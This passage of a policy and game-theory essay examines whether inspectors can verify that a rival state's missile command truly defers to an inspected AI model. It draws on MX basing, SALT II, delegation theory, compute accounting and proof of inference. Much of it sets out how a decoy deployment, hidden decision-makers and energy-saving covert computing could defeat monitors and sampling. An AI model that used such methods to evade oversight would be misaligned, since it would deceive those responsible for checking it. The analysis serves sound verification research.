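| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | 66% | over 99% |

The sample would have had only a 5% chance of finding a single extra MX, but that missile would have added only 10 warheads to a force of 2,000. Twenty extra missiles would have added 200 warheads, and the sample would probably have found at least one of them. Repeated sampling would also have helped. If the Soviet Union had made a fresh random choice each time and a single extra missile had stayed in place, the chance of finding it would have passed 50% after 14 rounds and reached 90% after 45.

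How the inspecting state uses its allowance also matters. Ten clusters contain 230 shelters. If the Soviet Union had instead opened 230 shelters at random across the whole system, it would have expected to find 10 missiles if the United States was honest and 11 if there were 20 extra ones. Chance alone would often shift the count by three or so, so the test would show almost nothing. Opening whole clusters works much better because each cluster was allowed only one missile, and barriers enforced that limit, so finding a second missile in a cluster would immediately reveal a violation.

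These calculations assume that the Soviet Union has a complete list of clusters and that nobody can remove the extra missile between the challenge and the opening. The mound and the slow roads were there to prevent such a removal. This method cannot detect missiles outside the clusters, however many shelter roofs are opened.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The MX plan shows that a convincing imitation only has to match the real thing in the ways an observer can measure. The same is true of a decoy deployment. The verified model at A's headquarters consumes power, exchanges messages with the staff and produces logs, much as it would if the generals obeyed it. The imitation adds little expense, because A has to install and run the model in either case. A's task is also easier than the Air Force's in one respect, because A can use the actual model that B examined, while the Air Force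 had to build dummies that resembled a missile.

The plan also suggests that B could count some things without learning everything about them. For example, A might let B confirm the total number of AI chips at a military site without showing which ones serve the missile command. That would protect some secrets while limiting what A could run there, although the count would miss any computing hidden elsewhere.

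An adversary learns something important by counting missiles, because nobody can carry out a missile attack without them. An MX weighed 96 tons and needed a launcher, a transporter and a road. A's second AI system is a file that someone can copy overnight and delete before an inspector arrives, and a mound of earth would not keep it in place. A group of officers making the decisions would need no special equipment, and B cannot count authority because it has no physical form.

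Sampling also loses most of its value. It suited the MX because it was likely to catch large-scale cheating, and small-scale cheating mattered little. But a single hidden decision-maker would make A's agreement with B worthless, so B would need to find a single violation. Sampling was unlikely to do that even with a list of 200 clusters, and B has no such list because A hasn't declared the other building.

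The largest difference between the two deceptions is what they hide. The Soviet Union would have known that 22 of every 23 shelters held dummies, and the United States would have helped it check the total number of missiles. The only secret would have been which shelter held the real missile. In a decoy deployment, B can easily find the verified model, and the secret is that this model isn't making the decisions. An equivalent fraud with the MX would have been to let Soviet satellites count 200 missiles that couldn't fly while the working ones stood outside the clusters. Opening the shelter roofs couldn't have exposed that fraud, even if more of them had been opened.

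### Could authority have a visible sign?

SALT II also had to deal with aircraft that looked alike but did different jobs. An air force may use the same basic aircraft as a bomber and as a tanker that refuels other aircraft, and analysts can't tell the two apart in satellite images by shape alone. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT II Text*, every aircraft of a listed type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber".

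The difference must be observable and must affect what the aircraft can do. A different coat of paint would be observable, but the aircraft could still drop bombs. Removing the electronics that release the bombs would affect its function, but no satellite would see the change. Rebuilding the fuselage so that it visibly had no room for bombs could meet both conditions.

Decision authority has no obvious feature of this kind. The verified model looks and runs the same whether or not the crews wait for its decisions. A sign on the door saying that the model must approve every order would be equivalent to the paint. The difference is in what the crews would do if the model refused an order, and an observer cannot see that until it refuses one.

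B might do better to look for such differences in the equipment around the model. If a launcher physically could not operate without a signal from the verified model, that would be a functional difference, and an inspector with access to the launcher might be able to observe it. SALT II's rule is encouraging because it required proof that an aircraft could not do something, and B needs the same kind of proof about every other route to the crews.

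A and B could also adopt the treaty's default by agreeing to treat every office or computer with a line to the missile crews as a possible decision-maker unless it has a visible feature that prevents it from giving orders. A would then have to disconnect its second AI system, declare it or break an explicit rule, and B would no longer have to prove that the system was making decisions. This would work only for connections that B could find. The Soviet Union could see an aircraft before asking what it was for, but B may never see the telephone on which the generals call the crews.

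## Does inspecting an AI commit a state to anything if it can hide another decision-maker?

B may never find every line to the missile crews, so it also has to ask whether A has any reason to leave decisions to the verified model. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices that depend on what others choose, have worked on a similar question since the 1950s. Their usual examples are delegates such as lawyers, managers and salespeople, who act for someone else, called the principal. A delegate can commit its principal, but usually only if the other side can see the delegate's real instructions, and B can't see what A has told the crews even though it can inspect the model.

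### How a delegate can commit its principal

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe a buyer who says $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about it, the bet restricts what the buyer can pay without giving the seller a reason to accept $16,000.

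An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. According to Schelling, the agent's instructions must be difficult or impossible to change, and the other side must be able to see both the instructions and their inflexibility.

The verified model could be an agent of this kind. Suppose A can hold its launchers back or advance them towards the border, while B can stand its forces down or mobilise them. The table gives an invented value for each outcome, and higher numbers are better.

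| | B stands down | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 2 |
| A advances | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 1 |

Without a delegate, A advances, because advancing earns it one more point whatever B does. B expects this and mobilises, so A gets 2 points and B gets 1, although both would prefer 3 each. These choices are the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

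Now suppose A hands the launchers to a model that always holds them back, and B can see that the model is in control and that A can't overrule it. B's best reply changes from mobilising to standing down, which gives it 3 instead of 2. A also gets 3, one more than before, because it has given up the option of advancing. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, delegation can bring about any outcome that nobody could improve on without making another player worse off.

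### Instructions that the rival cannot see

Suppose instead that B can see the model but can't see whether it controls the launchers. B has to act on what it believes, so A can give control to its generals without changing B's reply. If A did this and advanced, it would gain a point whichever reply B had chosen. B can work this out, so it mobilises, and A and B are back at 2 and 1.

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) studies this problem for secret contracts between principals and agents. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) summarises the main result: a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with secret contracts as with no delegation. Katz assumed it was common knowledge that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to serve its principal, and that the two had the same preferences about income and effort. When these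 conditions fail, as Katz thought they typically would, terms that a principal writes only to motivate the agent or share risk can commit the principal as a side effect. This exception probably helps B little, because A doesn't need a pay scheme to make software work hard, so a hidden AI system may fit Katz's assumptions better than a human agent would.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which secret delegation still benefits the principal, even though the players could have acted for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions, whether the game can repeat, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement. A and B would deal with each other for years, during which B might learn something about A's real arrangements.

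Koçkesen and Ok considered a rival who can see that the principal has hired an agent but can't see the contract. In their example, one player proposes a division of $6, keeping either $5 or $1, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. A responder without an agent accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. If the responder hires an agent, the proposer may infer that the agent probably has orders to reject $1, since paying an agent to accept it would waste money. The proposer then does better to offer $5. The argument requires that hiring the agent costs less than $4 in total and that nobody renegotiates the contract in secret. The proposer must also treat the hiring as deliberate. In other equilibria of the game, the proposer would take it for a mistake, so the responder hires nobody.

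B should not similarly conclude that A means to obey the model just because A paid for it and put up with inspections. An agent with orders to accept $1 is useless to the responder, but a model without authority could be very useful to A. It might persuade B to stand down while A advances, which is A's best outcome. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes a similar point about how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that costs paid up front are poor evidence of restraint because an aggressive state, which has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, would pay them too.

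### When the rival sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in what the rival observes can remove the benefit of committing first. Suppose A makes an irreversible choice to hold back or advance, and B receives a report of it that is right 99 times in 100. If B is certain that A has chosen to hold back, it will treat any report of an advance as one of the rare errors and stand down anyway. A would then do better to advance, so restraint by both sides is no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium where both make definite choices, A advances and B mobilises.

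Bagwell's result assumes that either report can follow either choice and that B has a single best reply to each choice. It also excludes mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on this exclusion. When the error is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation.

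In the game between A and B, with reports that are wrong 1% of the time, this equilibrium works as follows:

- A holds back 99% of the time and advances 1% of the time. A report of an advance is then equally likely to be true or false, so B is willing to respond either way.
- B always stands down after a report of restraint, and mobilises after about 51% of reports of an advance. That is just often enough to make A indifferent between its two choices.

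A's average payoff is 2.99, almost the full 3. If more than a quarter of the reports were wrong, this equilibrium would disappear, because A would do better by advancing even if B acted on every report.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin. First movers received A's payoffs from the table multiplied by 1.6, and second movers faced the same kind of choice as B. With a 1% error rate, the number of first movers, out of 20, who chose the equivalent of holding back rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. With experience, the players therefore moved away from Bagwell's equilibrium and towards the one van Damme and Hurkens favoured.

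Observation can also fail because it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the first mover costs even a little, both players get the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. If B were fully rational and certain of A's restraint, it would not pay for inspections, and A could then advance. In that analysis, commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the second mover can pay for a more precise signal.

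These replies to Bagwell show that B can tolerate occasional random errors. In the Berlin experiment, students drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether a report would be wrong, whereas in a decoy deployment A makes the report wrong deliberately. Suppose B's inspections never raise a false alarm and expose a decoy with probability p, in time for B to mobilise. If B stands down after a clean inspection, A gets 3 by holding back and an average of 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p, by advancing behind a decoy. Holding back is better for A only if p is above one half, and p is close to zero when an inspection covers only the verified model.

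### Programs that read each other

Software seems to avoid the problem of hidden instructions, because one program can read another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With the traditional payoffs, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also uses, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

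In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can compare its text with the other's. If both players submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both get 3. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

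In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always acts aggressively, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the lawyers know each other's type, both spouses do best by hiring flexible ones.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because two programs can behave identically and still differ in their text. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids this weakness. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. No opponent can exploit it, and two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough, although each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

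A decoy deployment violates an assumption shared by all this work, that the program a player reads is the program that acts. In Tennenholtz's model, the output of each program is the player's move. Critch and colleagues state that their results require "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures". Suppose A submits the cooperative program but its generals make the actual move. B's program reads A's, finds an exact match and cooperates. The generals defect, which B could not have predicted by reading A's program more carefully. A gets 5 and B gets 0, whereas B would have got 1 by ignoring A's program and defecting.

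In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that have only partial information about each other. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if it could replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the rival but takes any action the player wants. If both players can do this, reading programs achieves nothing, because the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A hidden decision-maker gives a state the same freedom without any change to its program, and under a mutual treaty both A and B might have one.

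Testing a program doesn't necessarily remove this freedom. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a rival sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs, the program's owner can make it behave differently on any other input. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

### When a decoy pays

Even if inspection can't guarantee that the model decides, it may make a decoy too risky. Four quantities determine whether A gains by running one rather than complying honestly:

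- G is what A gains if B never detects the decoy.
- L is what A loses if B detects it.
- C is the cost of running it, which A pays in either case.
- p is the probability of detection.

If p is the probability of detection, A's average gain from a decoy is (1 − p)G − pL − C, which is positive when p is below (G − C)/(G + L). In the small game above, G and L are both 1 and C is 0, so the threshold is one half.

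| G | L | C | Detection probability needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 30 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 30 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 390 | 2 | 0.20 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that A cares only about the average result and gains nothing from a decoy that B detects. Because p is A's own estimate, B can't deter A with a detection ability that A doesn't know about, but a reputation for good intelligence-gathering might deter A even if B doesn't deserve it.

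With a G of 10, B needs only a one in five chance of catching A. If G is 100, B needs to catch A three times in four, or else raise the penalty from 30 to 390. This is a reason to make agreements that lower G. If B has a 5% chance of discovering the decoy each year, and A can gain from it only later, the total chance of detection passes 20% in the fifth year but does not reach 75% until the 28th.

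Raising L may be difficult when G is large. Schelling observed that a negotiator can pledge a reputation only if others will find out what happened, so A's reputation does little to guarantee a promise that A can break in secret. Patell and Guest add that a state with an overwhelming advantage from AI might no longer depend on other countries' goodwill. Penalties that look severe when A signs the treaty could therefore matter little to A by the time B discovers the decoy.

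The chips and electricity for a second AI system may be only a small part of C. A also has to run two commands. The crews have to know whose orders to follow when the headquarters and the generals disagree, and a misunderstanding in a crisis could be disastrous. Keeping the records consistent also takes time, because headquarters staff have to produce an order and a ruling to match each real decision. This delay hardly matters for a maintenance schedule, but it could matter a great deal when commanders have only minutes to respond to a warning.

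Each person who knows about the arrangement increases both p and C, the latter because A has to vet and watch them. If 50 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. With five people, it is about 5%. A hidden AI system could do some of the work of staff, so fewer people would need to be involved.

A also has to deal with the model's rulings. If the model refuses an order that the generals want, they have to drop the order or have the crews carry it out anyway. Launchers that move after a recorded refusal contradict the log, and B's satellites may photograph them. If the model can also issue orders, A has to cancel the ones it dislikes without B noticing that nothing happened. But if the generals override the model only on the gravest orders, C stays low and B has few contradictions to find before those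 orders are given.

As the table shows, raising C from 2 to 6 halves the detection probability that B needs when G is 10, but hardly changes it when G is 100. Making a decoy inconvenient can therefore discourage cheating when the advantage is modest, but not when it is decisive.

### The honest state's problem

Suppose A has no hidden decision-maker and wants B to believe it. Schelling noted that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, since a doctor can vouch for a person's health and an auditor for a company's accounts. A's claim is true but harder to vouch for, because it is a claim that something does not exist.

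Patell and Guest find the same difficulty in proving restraint. Rivals would need to believe that the AI systems they know about are safe and that there are no highly capable systems they don't know about. Confirming the second might require fairly invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes this approach, known as compute accounting, which aims to show that compliant activities account for all large-scale AI computing. This would help A rule out a large hidden system, but not a small one or a group of officers.

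An honest A may be worse off if B remains suspicious after a clean inspection. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 60% chance that A is running a decoy and will advance. In the small game, B prefers to mobilise if it thinks an advance is more likely than not. If an inspection would expose a decoy 20% of the time, a clean result lowers B's estimate only to about 55%, so B still mobilises. The honest A then gets 1, its worst outcome in the table, and would have been better off with no treaty. If the inspection would expose a decoy half the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 43%, B stands down, and both get 3.

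An honest A should therefore want B to be good at catching cheats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compares rival states to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should pay for it, because they can't do business until both have one. Similarly, a state may gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

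A could apply this by helping to pay for B's inspections or by opening more of its command to them. This would be better evidence of honesty than the money A spent on the model, because a cheating state has much more to fear from a higher p than an honest one does. But B would learn little from an offer to open only the headquarters if the generals worked somewhere else. A refusal to open another building also wouldn't prove that A was cheating.

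Even if B came to trust A's current government, it might not trust the next one. Patell and Guest point out that a state's decision-makers change over time, and that those who stay may change their aims as their power grows. A could sign the treaty honestly and set up a hidden command years later, while the verified model still runs at headquarters.

An honest A also has to prepare for the model's failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments can backfire by preventing recourse when the stakes are high. If A were cautious, it would want officers who could take over if the model broke down or mistook a test flight for an attack. Those officers would need their own line to the crews and practice in giving them orders, and a hidden decision-maker would need the same things. A could declare the officers so that B knew whom to watch, but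 B would still have only A's word that there was no second group.

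## How much can be proved about which AI models are running?

If B's inspectors look only at the verified model, they have little chance of exposing a decoy, so B would also want to know what else A's computers are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how states might check this for very large AI projects through compute accounting, which means confirming that the work a state declares accounts for nearly all the computing its AI chips did. Chips are easier to track than the other things AI needs, since electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space.

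### Four checks and six layers

The paper divides the task into four checks. In the case of A and B, they would establish that:

1. A's declared computing happened as A described it. For example, the verified model, and not some other model, produced the rulings in the log.
2. The declared models and outputs have the properties that the agreement requires.
3. The computers at A's declared sites did no large undeclared work.
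4. A has no large undeclared sites, and no large collection of chips spread over many small ones.

The first check covers B's identity claim, and the second covers its properties claim. None of the checks covers the authority claim, because the paper deals with rules about models, data and code, not with what people do with a model's output.

The paper then describes six "layers" of verification:

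| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they have run | States may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors measure power use and re-run samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
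| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Effectiveness is unclear |

Each layer includes a method for each of the four checks, so in principle any layer could verify an agreement alone, with the others as backup. But a state that wants to cheat has to get past only one check, so the chance of catching it depends on the weakest one. Suppose B has a 90% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three checks, but only a 15% chance of finding an undeclared site. A would use an undeclared site, and raising the other three figures to 99% would not improve B's 15% chance of catching it. A second, independent way of finding hidden sites that also worked 15% of the time would raise the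 chance to about 28%.

The paper allows for one exception, which is that A could split a large violation between declared and undeclared sites so that each part fell below the threshold. It therefore suggests setting a lower threshold for each check than for the whole agreement.

### Proving that a named model gave an answer

For the first check, Harack and colleagues describe how a state could prove that a particular model produced a particular output, even if the output is secret. They call the evidence a proof of inference. At A's headquarters, the process could work like this:

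1. A gives B an inference plan before the model enters service. The plan lists the machines that will run the model and the kinds of request it may answer. It also contains the model's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, which would come out differently if anyone changed them.
2. B confirms that the plan complies with the treaty and that the fingerprint matches the model its experts examined.
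3. When an order reaches the model, the machine saves an inference transcript, which contains at least the fingerprint, the input and the output.
4. The machine sends B a cryptographic commitment to the transcript. This is another short code, and B can't work out the order from it. But A can't alter the transcript afterwards, because the new version would no longer match the code.
5. Later, B picks some of the commitments at random. A sends the matching transcripts to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected and secured, where neither can read the data.
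6. The data centre confirms that each transcript matches its commitment, runs the model again on the same input, and reports whether the output is the same.

A has to commit to the transcripts before B chooses which ones to check, because otherwise A could prepare honest transcripts for those cases alone. Suppose the model issues 10,000 rulings in a year and A falsifies 100 of the transcripts. If B checks 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false transcript. If A falsifies only one, the chance is 3%.

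Harack and colleagues suggest random checks because re-running everything could take too much computing. That is a serious problem for a commercial service with millions of users, but a missile command issues far fewer orders. B might be able to check every ruling, which would avoid the risk that a random sample misses the one that mattered.

The states would also have to agree on when to run the checks. A would want a delay, so that its orders were no longer sensitive when the data centre processed them. B would want to learn of a violation in time to respond.

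Confidential computing, a set of security features in some chips, is a faster alternative to re-running the model. The chip runs an agreed program on data that outsiders can't read, then signs a statement of what it ran. B could check the signature almost immediately, but it would have to trust the chip.

### How much of this exists

Some of these parts are ordinary technology, while others are still ideas. The table shows the status of each as Harack and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* described it in 2025.

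| Part | Position |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | Mature technology |
| Signed statements from AI chips | Available on some leading chips, but probably open to attack |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a result mathematically without revealing the data | Too slow for large-scale use |
| Exact repetition of a model's answers | Should be possible, but needs engineering work |
| Network hardware that commits to all of a site's data traffic | Cost and difficulty at scale unknown |
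| Neutral data centre | Needs a realistic plan |
| Chips that run only licensed models | Speculative |

In one small pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used confidential computing to run private safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. An open-source tool can also produce a limited certificate of how a model was made. B's position would be harder, because A would control the building and the staff, and the chip's manufacturer might also be on A's side. The security record of such chips is not reassuring. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in technologies of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification.

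*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. These records would provide evidence for the first and third checks, but the proposal does not cover undeclared computers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though inspectors can't watch continuously. It also reports that Brundage and others consider the most demanding level of AI audit "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level would include short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. B would probably want something close to it at a missile command.

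### What a complete proof would leave open

If all the parts worked, B would know that this model produced this output from this input on this machine. Harack and colleagues think verified hardware could also show that only an agreed set of models had ever been in the machine's memory. Together these proofs would settle the identity claim, and A could no longer replace the model with a more compliant one without B finding out.

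B still wouldn't know whether anyone acted on the output. Everything in the proof, from the fingerprint to the output, exists by the time the model finishes its answer, and the crews act afterwards. If the model refuses an order, B receives the same valid proof of the refusal whether the crews obey it or carry out the order anyway. Better cryptography can't distinguish the two cases, because the data it protects is identical in both.

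The proof is also limited in what it can show about the model's inputs. It can confirm that the model received a certain radar report, but not that the report was true or that the staff had passed on every other report.

Harack and colleagues make a related point in explaining why rules about using AI are harder to verify than rules about developing it. In their example, a request to find weaknesses in a computer system could come from someone paid to protect it or someone planning to attack it, and the transcripts could be identical. An inspector would have to know the context to tell whether the use was allowed.

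### Adding up the work of the chips

A proof about one machine also does not show what the machine beside it is doing. Harack and colleagues say their methods for controlling deployed models are not designed to prove anything about computers outside the agreement's controls. Compute accounting would address part of this gap by checking declared sites for undeclared work.

The simplest version counts chip-hours. Suppose a site runs 1,000 chips for 100 hours, which makes 100,000 chip-hours. Each chip could do at most 100 units of work an hour, but chips rarely reach their maximum, partly because they have to wait for data. A declares 4.5 million units of work, and B has to decide how many chip-hours that should have taken:

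- If B assumes that the chips ran at 45% of their maximum, the declared work accounts for all 100,000 chip-hours.
- If A's engineers actually reached 50%, the declared work took only 90,000 chip-hours. A could have used the other 10,000 for something else, and B's calculation would not show it.
- If B assumes 50% to be safe, and an honest A managed only 45%, then 10,000 chip-hours seem to be missing.

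*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that real chips run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their maximum, depending on the hardware, the task and the programming. B could reduce false alarms by helping A's engineers reach the efficiency B assumes, but that would give technology to a rival.

B could instead estimate the amount of work from the electricity the chips use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much this would reveal, using Nvidia A100 chips. Such estimates are difficult because some operations need much more energy than others. Switching from long, precise numbers to short, rough ones changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Even within one format, the choice of numbers changed it by a factor of almost two. A cheat can therefore do the declared work in an energy-saving way and use the saved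 energy for hidden work, and the meter will still show a believable total.

The amount of hidden work is limited by the energy that the cheat can save and by the time that the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, and hidden work can run γ times as fast, the time limit is (1 − h) × γ. The worst case for the inspector is where the two limits meet. Kimpson and colleagues put this at h = 0.42, with hidden work in a short number format that runs twice as fast (γ = 2). That gives 0.58 × 2 = 1.16, so a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity.

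That figure is an upper bound that assumes every factor favors the cheat. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. The true worst case for these chips lies somewhere between the two figures.

Inspectors can lower the upper bound if they know more. In this table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Hidden work that the meter can't exclude |
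|---|---|
| Inspectors confirm the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| They re-run that work and know the chip's operating speed | 34% |
| The hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI computations that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was in active use throughout | 5.9% |

Inspectors can't yet meet the second condition because they have no deployable way to confirm a chip's operating speed independently. The third condition is an assumption about what the cheat is doing. The researchers also give no figure for a whole site, and they took their energy readings from the chips themselves. B would need its own meter, which would probably be less precise.

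A third version of compute accounting uses the pattern of power use instead of the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or running inference, the two permitted activities, and set a monitor to raise an alarm when the current no longer resembled those recordings. On the test day, the chip repeatedly switched from inference to forbidden training and back. The monitor detected all 188 complete training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

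These results are impressive, but they depend on recordings that contain only permitted work. The monitor used 340 five-second samples of such work to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to them, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. It also raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no warning of the failure. B would have to be sure that A ran only permitted work during the recordings.

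B has a more basic difficulty with this method, because Kimpson was looking for training, which draws current in a different pattern from inference. A's second system may have finished training long ago and now run only inference to answer the generals' questions. The verified model also runs inference. The experiment used one small model and didn't test whether the sensor could distinguish two models that were both running inference.

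### The gap of scale

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is roughly what the most powerful models require. A much lower threshold could mean inspecting consumer electronics. According to the paper, smaller deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

If A declares a site with 100,000 chips and B can measure the site's work to within 2%, up to 2,000 chips' worth of work is uncertain. The 2% figure is generous to B, because the best bound that Kimpson and colleagues found for a single chip was 5.9%. If that bound applied to every chip at the site, up to 5,900 chips' worth of work would be uncertain.

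Now suppose the generals' second system runs on two servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips are 0.016% of the site, so A could run 125 copies of the system within the 2% margin. B's measurements would have to be 125 times as precise to detect a single copy.

Tracking the chips themselves has the same problem. The paper suggests that inspectors could verify the location and owner of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. If A had secretly moved 2,000 of its 100,000 chips to another building, checking 1,000 at random would almost certainly reveal that some were missing. If A had moved only 16, the chance of finding any missing would be about 15%.

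Some chips might not be in the sample. The paper says that states could exempt people who own only a few chips, and that chips made before the agreement would be hard to trace. Harack and colleagues add that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A hidden decision-maker might therefore run on hardware that no inspector was tracking.

Two of the six layers, security features in chips and network taps, might work at a smaller scale. They could in principle show every use of a powerful model if its weights were encrypted and only chips with these controls could decrypt them. This might stop the generals from running an extra copy of the verified model elsewhere, but they could still use a different model that had never been under such controls.

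A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require a state to switch off the AI chips at a declared site if inspectors can't be confident that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. The inspectors would then have to keep confirming that the chips stay off. The draft is mainly about large-scale training. Applied to A's headquarters, the same rule might mean switching off every AI chip except those that ran the verified model. B could then stop measuring what the other chips were doing, but it would still have to find any chips in the generals' building.

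### Why large projects are easier to check

The case for optimism about large projects is fairly strong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines plausible answers to all the practical problems it identifies, which include a range of ways to evade the checks. The layers of checks also reinforce one another. To tamper with thousands of chips, for instance, A would need engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Large projects already involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini.

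Harack and colleagues think that states could design, make and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that it will probably be possible to circumvent the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress, and that automation may reduce the number of people who could reveal a violation.

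Most of these advantages disappear when the project is small. The same paper says it isn't clear that advanced AI has to run at large scale to be dangerous, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Those purposes could well include advising a few generals on when to move launchers. Harack and colleagues give further reasons why AI use is harder to regulate than AI development. People can run models in many places and on many kinds of equipment, checks on use expose more private information, and even a little use can do serious harm.

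The gap will probably widen, because chips are improving and algorithms need less computing to do the same work. A system that needs 16 chips today may need fewer in a few years, while B's margin of error at a large site could still be thousands of chips.

The officers with a telephone don't need any chips, so even a complete account of A's computing would not rule them out.

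## Can weapons and command systems be made to require the verified model's consent?

B could ask that A's launchers work only with the verified model's approval. The generals could keep their second AI system and their telephone, but their orders would have no effect on a launcher until the model approved them. B would then have to examine A's launchers instead of searching every building where someone might be giving orders.

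### How a consent lock would work

The approval would carry a digital signature, a code that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number called a key. Anyone with a matching public number can check that the signature belongs to the message, but can't produce a valid signature for a different one. At A's missile command, the process could work like this:

1. The staff submit an order that names one launcher, one action and a period in which the crew may carry it out.
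2. If the model approves, sealed hardware attached to its computer signs the approval. The key never leaves that hardware.
3. The order and the signature go to the launcher.
4. A lock inside the launcher checks the signature, the launcher's number and the time, and confirms that nobody has used this approval before.
5. If everything matches, the lock connects the firing circuit. The crew still have to fire the missile.

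Without these details, the generals could cheat easily. If approvals never expired, they could collect a hundred during exercises and use them in a war. If the staff could copy the key, they could sign orders that were never submitted to the model. B would also want proof of inference, to confirm that the hardware signed only the verified model's rulings.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

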